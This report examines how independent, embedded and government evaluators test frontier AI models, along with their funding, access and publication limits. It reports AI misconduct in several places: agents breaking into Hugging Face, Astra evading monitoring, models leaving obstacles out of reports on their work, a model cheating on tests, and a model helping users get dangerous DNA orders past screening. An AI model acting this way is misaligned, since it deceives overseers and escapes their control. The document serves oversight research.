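GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with a High rating for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released publicly. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the models' ratings. OpenAI could have argued that its five tests were inconclusive, and thezvi credits it for not doing so.

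The rating is still only modest evidence of candour, because it didn't stop the release and many customers and investors want a model that can speed up AI research. Other admissions in the same system card are more convincing because they have no value as advertising. OpenAI reported that early versions had become easier to jailbreak, that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, and that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

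OpenAI has also accepted setbacks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that cared only about shipping on time would have done neither, although the break-in was already public and doing nothing would have harmed OpenAI too.

Outsiders see only the bad news that a developer chooses to publish. Admissions of this kind show that OpenAI doesn't suppress everything unfavourable, but they can't show that it would publish a result that threatened a whole product line.

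### Who pays for outside tests

Outside evaluators can be more independent, depending partly on their funding. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, as it states on its website. It is funded mainly by philanthropy, and its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts free tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Long tests use many tokens, so METR's work would become more expensive if a developer stopped providing them.

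SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some tests and accepts no funding for others. Its principles for model assessment promise that it will disclose the funding arrangement in every public report and never accept money that depends on the result. According to its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio also has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, so it doesn't rely on developers for all its income.

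Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Faculty's report is critical, Accenture could lose other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee.

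A developer can also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch withheld some material as a check. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

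When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That score doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the company had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power. But the funding arrangement made an innocent explanation harder to accept. If OpenAI had paid for the benchmark without seeing the solutions, nobody would have had to rely on its promise.

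### How much access evaluators get

An evaluator with no financial ties can still miss a dangerous ability if the developer gives it too little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels and matches them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

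| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including with refusals and filters removed | Basic facts about training data, the system prompt, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
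| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

The level of access affects what an evaluator can find. With AL1 access, an evaluator who suspects sandbagging can only try more prompts. AL2 allows further training, which was the best available way to bring out a hidden ability in the password experiments. More access can also prevent false alarms, because an evaluator with enough time can repeat a surprising result and look for an innocent cause.

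Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that an evaluator with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. They found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, which is considered appropriate for most evaluations under the code.

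Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers, and staff have to supervise the work. A longer test may also examine a version that changes before release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and access through the developer's own servers, and that AL2 is clearly feasible. They assigned access levels using public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than those levels reflect. The code is also open to interpretation, and a regulator might disagree with how they match it to the three levels.

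### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra under these terms. It received access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December.

SecureBio had good access to the model. OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It also suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio had less time than the European code recommends. It had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and only five of them came after the updated versions arrived. It had even less time for GPT-5.5, which it tested from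 2 to 9 April.

The most important finding was that, with OpenAI's filters switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Earlier models had refused them all. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user a method that works on dangerous sequences. The filters blocked every request, but SecureBio still wanted the model itself to refuse, because a user might jailbreak the filters or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer.

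OpenAI's updated version refused every request in the test, which is good evidence that an evaluator without any legal power can improve a model before release. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI would act on a finding that required a longer repair or a delayed launch, because this repair took about a week and didn't visibly delay the launch. The result also doesn't show how the new version responds to similar requests outside the test, and SecureBio had little time to check.

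If SecureBio had found a serious problem on 13 November, OpenAI would have had one full working day before the release date. An evaluator in that position knows that a late finding could force the client to postpone the launch. A developer could reduce this pressure by setting the release date only after it receives the final report.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. A contract seen by Reuters allowed a developer to block the release of confidential information.

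Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. The companies worried mainly that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. That worry is reasonable, but details of how a model was trained can be trade secrets that evaluators need to judge its risk.

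A redaction does less harm if the evaluator can say whether it affects the conclusions. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, it removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of the assurances OpenAI had given. Lucas Sato of METR listed these redactions publicly and said that none of them affected the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed. They had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

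The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows a less visible kind of influence. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, although they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that they had made some decisions about the report partly out of concern that a harsh one might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

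This is the most direct evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. It comes from the evaluators themselves, who praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. A reader can't tell how different the report would have been if the law had required OpenAI to give them access.

### Whether dependent evaluators are worth having

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence conclude that outside evaluators engaged by developers do more harm than good. Developers decide who gets access, when and on what terms, so an evaluator who criticises them too strongly may lose the access needed to work. Many evaluators have worked for AI companies or later join one. Policymakers may nonetheless take an evaluator's silence as independent confirmation that a model is safe.

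The campaigners also object to the burden of proof. Outsiders now have to show that a model is dangerous, usually within a few weeks. The campaigners think the developer should have to show that it is safe, because experts have warned that the technology could cause human extinction. They add that a test result is of little use unless somebody has to act on it, and that evaluation work draws money and talent away from the campaign for laws that would require such action.

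Defenders reply that some laws already exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that governments can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. They argue that organisations developing the methods today make stronger laws easier to pass and enforce. They attribute the exchange of staff to a shortage of people outside the AI companies who know how to test these models, and note that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason.

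Evaluators have also published results that embarrassed the companies they depend on. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refused over 90%. METR reported that the same model cheated more than any other public model it had tested. OpenAI later gave both organisations access again.

The published criticism shows that evaluators do more than promote the companies, but they may still be under pressure, since nobody can count the criticisms they softened or left out. The campaigners are also right that these evaluators can't stop a release. The outside finding that took Fable 5 off the market in June came from Amazon and had its effect through the government. But the evaluators' lack of power is as much a reason to give them legal rights as to abandon their work. Without SecureBio's test,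 OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 Astra with the weaker refusals.

### A randomised trial of auditors

No one has run an experiment on how AI evaluators are affected by who selects and pays them. The best causal evidence comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, which required certain plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

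The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover an honest audit. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, probably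 because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

The Gujarat trial shows that auditors can routinely produce false reports when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that different terms can largely correct this. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. It also doesn't show how often AI evaluators mislead anyone. A second engineer can measure a chimney's pollution with the same equipment, whereas an AI model's highest ability is unknown and two honest evaluators may disagree about it. The Gujarat auditors were also competing for cheap, routine work, while METR takes no fee and has a scientific reputation to lose.

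METR and SecureBio resemble the auditors in Gujarat's old system in one respect, which is that the company being examined decides whether to let them in. A government or industry body could copy parts of the new system by collecting money from all developers and assigning evaluators itself. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations. It would be easier to have a second team rerun a random sample of each evaluator's tests, with every evaluator knowing in advance that this might happen. These checks would catch careless or dishonest work, but not a weakness in elicitation that both teams shared.

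### What has come of the pledges to embed evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

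OpenAI signed its agreements with four evaluators in November. The table lists some of the main terms at both companies, as reported by Reuters and thezvi.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access to risk assessment | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
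| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

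SecureBio's arrangement with Anthropic seems to conflict with SecureBio's own principles, which give it control over its public reports on model assessments, although reviewing a chapter of a company's report may not count as a model assessment. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the trial period. But an evaluator that hopes for a better arrangement has a reason to avoid offending the company during the trial.

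OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Thezvi notes that the agreements are short pilots, that evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and that OpenAI limits which staff they can speak to. METR's study covers misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, said the terms made it easy for the company to hide things.

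So far, the pilots show only that OpenAI will accept outside scrutiny on subjects it has agreed in advance. OpenAI can fairly reply that no law required it to run them, that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, and that pilots are a sensible way to develop them. The pilots would support that defence if the next agreements were wider in scope. OpenAI plans a longer study with Transluce in early 2027 and has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader study of its monitoring.

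Even broad access may not be enough for a thorough audit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight that people had asked for. Both could be right, because six people can find real problems but be unable to show that there are no others.

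Outside evaluators have produced some useful early results. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Separately, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses.

It is much harder for an outside evaluator to confirm that nothing is wrong than to confirm a problem. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here, since an evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a staff pass and still see only what the company shows them. Apollo, for example, will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. If Apollo picked 30,000 sessions at random and found no attempts, it could say with 95% confidence that attempts occur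 in fewer than about one session in 10,000, provided that it would recognise one. It could not draw that conclusion if OpenAI picked the sessions.

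## Government evaluators: independence, secrecy and track record

Government institutes such as CAISI (now CAISSI) and UK AISI earn nothing from a model's release, so they lose no revenue if a result is unfavourable. They may also know more than anyone else about who would misuse a model. But they answer to politicians, who may prefer some results to others, and they keep many of their findings secret.

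### What governments can do that others cannot

An intelligence agency may know that a group tried to make a chemical weapon and at which step it failed. A tester with that information can check whether a model supplies the missing step, while a private evaluator has to guess which step to test. This knowledge can also guide the choice of tests. When CAISSI and Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

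Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to a CAISI statement reported by the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet in May. The statement also said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. How much developers remove can affect the test scores. When CAISI compared three American models with a Chinese one in July, the American models ran without their outer filters but kept their trained refusals, and any refusals would have lowered their scores.

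Most government testers can't require developers to give them access to a model. In the United States and Britain, developers give access voluntarily, so the institutes share some of METR's and SecureBio's reasons for staying on good terms with them. The US government can put more pressure on a company than a non-profit can, as the June export order showed. But a licence requirement controls who may use a model and gives testers no right to examine it.

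CAISSI also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. If testing one model thoroughly against one kind of attacker costs about $580,000, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about 17 such tests a year.

Governments have their own interests in the results. American officials want American companies to lead the world in AI, and they may want grounds for restricting a company they distrust. But when the government is buying AI, it has reason to want accurate evaluations, because a buyer gains nothing from an inflated score. NIST describes an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement.

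### The American centre in 2026

The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in 2025. In April 2026, the White House asked its leader, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, some officials felt that the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The White House could also have had a legitimate concern about him testing his former employer's models.

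In May, under its next director, Chris Fall, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials then had CAISI take the announcement down while they finished an executive order.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The Journal's sources considered it a victory for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week names security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI, which supports the view that CAISI was losing influence.

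About a week later, according to the same unnamed sources, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally.

The public record only partly fits this account. CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July on its cover but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it well after the reported instruction. CAISI and UK AISI published another assessment of a Chinese model on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Officials may have lifted the halt for Chinese models, or it may never have covered them. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

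That month the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News (2026) reported that it had still not released the framework on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records under freedom of information law and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus describes the framework as a way to decide which models companies may release, which sounds stronger than a voluntary scheme. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

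In September, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force that reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By the end of that month, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

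Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting as director. Some people thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics feared officials would alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

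Much of this history comes from anonymous sources. They describe pressure over who leads the centre and what it publishes, but none describes an official changing a test result. The pressure could still affect results, because staff who have seen one director leave within days may hesitate to report something the White House won't like.

### What the centre has published since October

CAISSI has continued to publish guidance, so Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover cases in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Under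 the practices, developers should expect agents to find security mistakes in test environments, as OpenAI's did in July.

DualChem followed on 28 October. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on its 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. On 24 November, CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

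These publications could help others improve their tests, but none is a CAISSI assessment of a named model. A foreign government deciding whether to allow GPT-6.2 Astra in its hospitals could use them to design its own tests, but could not learn from them what CAISSI found when it tested a model.

### Assessments of Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan also requires CAISI to assess American systems, but the instruction to publish applies only to the Chinese ones, so the published record is one-sided by design.

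The imbalance also has a practical cause. Most leading Chinese models have published weights, so CAISI can run them on its own computers without the developer's permission or a promise of confidentiality. American developers, by contrast, give it access to unreleased models that contain trade secrets.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

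Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim roughly matches CAISI's measurements, but the second is a political conclusion, since a company might reasonably accept a weaker model that it can run on its own computers. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the term "adversary AI" for Chinese models, which doesn't belong in a neutral measurement.

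The comparison of safeguards is also open to a technical objection. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on and Chinese models without any added filters. CAISI explained that this matches how the models would run if users hosted the Chinese ones themselves. The test is fair for those users, but a company that offers a Chinese model as a service could add filters, and the test provides little evidence of how safe that product would be.

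### How far behind DeepSeek was

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best example of how much an evaluation's result depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) concluded in May that the model was at the level of GPT-5, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI reached its figure with a statistical model much like the one NIST recommends. It measures ability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

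The two sides disagree because the size of the gap varies greatly from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | Content | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Public science questions | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public mathematics problems | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public coding tasks | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% |
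| PortBench | Private coding tasks | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's model did much worse on the two benchmarks with unpublished tasks. Contamination of the public benchmarks could explain only part of this, because the model also trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The science and mathematics tests in the table are nearly saturated, which could hide differences between models. DeepSeek's model may also be weaker at long tasks with tools than at answering questions.

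CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. Two of them, cyber security and abstract reasoning, each depended on a single benchmark, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. If CAISI had counted only mathematics and science, the model would have looked about as good as Opus 4.6, and the lag would have been about two months. The eight-month estimate is defensible for a government that cares about hacking, but it is not a general measure of how far Chinese AI lags.

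CAISI took several steps to limit bias. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly, and says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Readers can't verify that last claim because CAISI didn't publish a dated list of the benchmarks beforehand.

### Findings that favour the Chinese models

CAISI has also published results that did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. It also found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in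 English.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports mixed results. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights when it came out in June. It matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, in cyber security. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build an exploit when CAISI gave no malicious reason for the task.

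These findings suggest that CAISI was not simply producing propaganda. But they are weaker evidence of independence than they appear, because either result can be useful to the government. It can cite a weak Chinese model as evidence that America leads, or a strong one to argue for tighter export controls and more money for security agencies.

Other results agree with CAISI's on the main points. UK AISI worked with CAISI on Kimi K3 and also found that the model trailed the leading American ones. The Decoder reported in the summer that, on UK AISI's figures, open-weight models were four months behind the frontier in cyber performance, the same lag that CAISI found for GLM-5.2. Z.ai agrees that GLM-5.2 led open-weight models, but claims that it codes about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, however, it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap too large to be due to chance.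 PortBench is private, so Z.ai can't check whether the tasks are fair.

### UK AISI

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. It is not a regulator, and no law obliges developers to give it their models. Its department promotes AI investment in Britain, so it too has reasons to keep the companies content. It still publishes results for named American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and both versions of GPT-6 Astra that it ran on Zero Energy. Since the summer, the public has learned more about the hacking ability of new American models from the British institute than from the American one.

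UK AISI is also unusually open about what its tests leave out. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They explained that they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They also warned that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wide uncertainty interval because it came from a single benchmark.

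Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. A model that averages 17 steps has therefore done less than half the work of the attack.

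One success in ten runs gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45%, so the institutes could say little about how often Kimi K3 would succeed. They concluded only that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access, which one success under those conditions is enough to show.

Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, but their assessment could still help companies with weak defences judge how quickly to improve them. If Kimi K3 had done as well as the leading American models, four days would have been very little warning.

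### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the legal power that the American and British institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand technical access, including to source code.

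A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In principle, these powers remove the main weakness of voluntary testing, which is that a developer can refuse.

The Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, so it is less useful for deciding whether a company should release a model in the first place. A legal right to test also doesn't give evaluators skilled staff, secret intelligence or a good harness. A developer that cooperates only because it has to may supply only what the law requires, without advising evaluators on how to get the best from its model. OpenAI gave SecureBio such advice voluntarily.

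The Commission's powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge them by results. The number of formal evaluations would be a poor measure of their effect, because a developer that knows it could be fined may hand over documents or fix a problem before the Commission starts an evaluation.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Test questions lose much of their value once developers can train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason, and that Scale had kept DualChem's data away from the models. In July, NIST opened a platform that grades models on data it doesn't share (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Some results are also dangerous to publish. A report explaining how a model broke into a hardened browser could help someone else do it.

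Secrecy also means that faults in a test can persist for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath. Readers know that AISI misconfigured a router in Zero Energy only because AISI told them. A government that published only "12 successes in 12 runs" would have given the public a wrong idea of what the Astra models had done.

Governments can avoid much of this drawback by publishing their methods and keeping the test content secret. CAISI came close to this with GLM-5.2. It published the number of tasks, the computing budget, the settings and the state of each model's safeguards, but withheld PortBench and its biology questions. These details help outsiders interpret the scores. For example, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking puzzles, and CAISI put "± 2.9" beside the score. With 285 puzzles, 2.9 points is one standard error, so the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from roughly 34% to 45%.

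A US official defended the June export order by saying that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. In CAISI's tests, described in the same report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, which supports the official's claim. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the hacking puzzles, by 70.5% to 65.6%, but that difference could be due to chance. If the government had published such figures with the order, Anthropic and outside experts could have argued about the evidence itself.

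CAISI did not publish how many of its private questions have faults. It could find out without releasing them by letting outside experts with security clearance inspect a random sample. If they checked 60 questions and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the set were faulty. UK AISI could also rerun some of CAISI's private tests, and CAISI could publish old questions as it replaced them. CAISI could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before testing to prove that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the questions.

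Software may help too. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it. Such tools could let an outsider run a new model on a secret test and receive only the score, or let a government test a developer's model without either side revealing its secrets.

For unreleased American models, CAISSI could publish a short statement on the day of release saying which dangers it had tested for, how much access and time it had, and whether it agreed with the developer's rating. None of this would help an attacker. Such a statement in June would have settled what CAISSI thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

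The case for keeping the August framework secret is much weaker. It contains rules for deciding when a model needs restrictions, not test questions, and the government could remove any passage that described an attack. Developers can hardly follow a voluntary framework without knowing its rules, so secrecy mainly keeps the rules from everyone else. It would therefore do little to stop developers from aiming just below the thresholds, which officials might offer as a reason for it. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that the secrecy invites corruption and abuse, as well as mistakes that more openness would prevent. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions publicly. If the criteria were published, outsiders could check whether the government held Anthropic,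 OpenAI and their Chinese competitors to the same standard.

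## Decision analysis: how much confidence each decision needs

A single standard for every developer would have to specify how likely a danger must be to justify withholding a model. A test score alone can't supply that figure, because it also depends on how common dangerous models are, how often the test is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Decision analysis combines these factors and, even with made-up numbers, helps show which quantities could change a decision.

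### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, and 200 of them (20%) have a dangerous ability. A test flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. These figures and the costs used later are invented.

| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Safe models | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

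Of the 780 models with a clean result, 60 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 7.7%. A flag raises it to 64% (140 of 220). Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without the table:

chance of danger after a clean result = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 7.7%

To decide whether 7.7% is low enough, let H be the cost of needlessly holding back a safe model. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, meaning the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model instead of holding it. If the chance of danger is *p*, releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × M, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × H. Holding is cheaper when *p* × M is the larger of the two, which is the case when

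*p* > H / (H + M)

If M is 20 times H, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the developer should hold the model despite its clean result. If M is ten times H, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the developer should release it. Two people who agree on what the test found can therefore disagree about the release because they weigh M against H differently.

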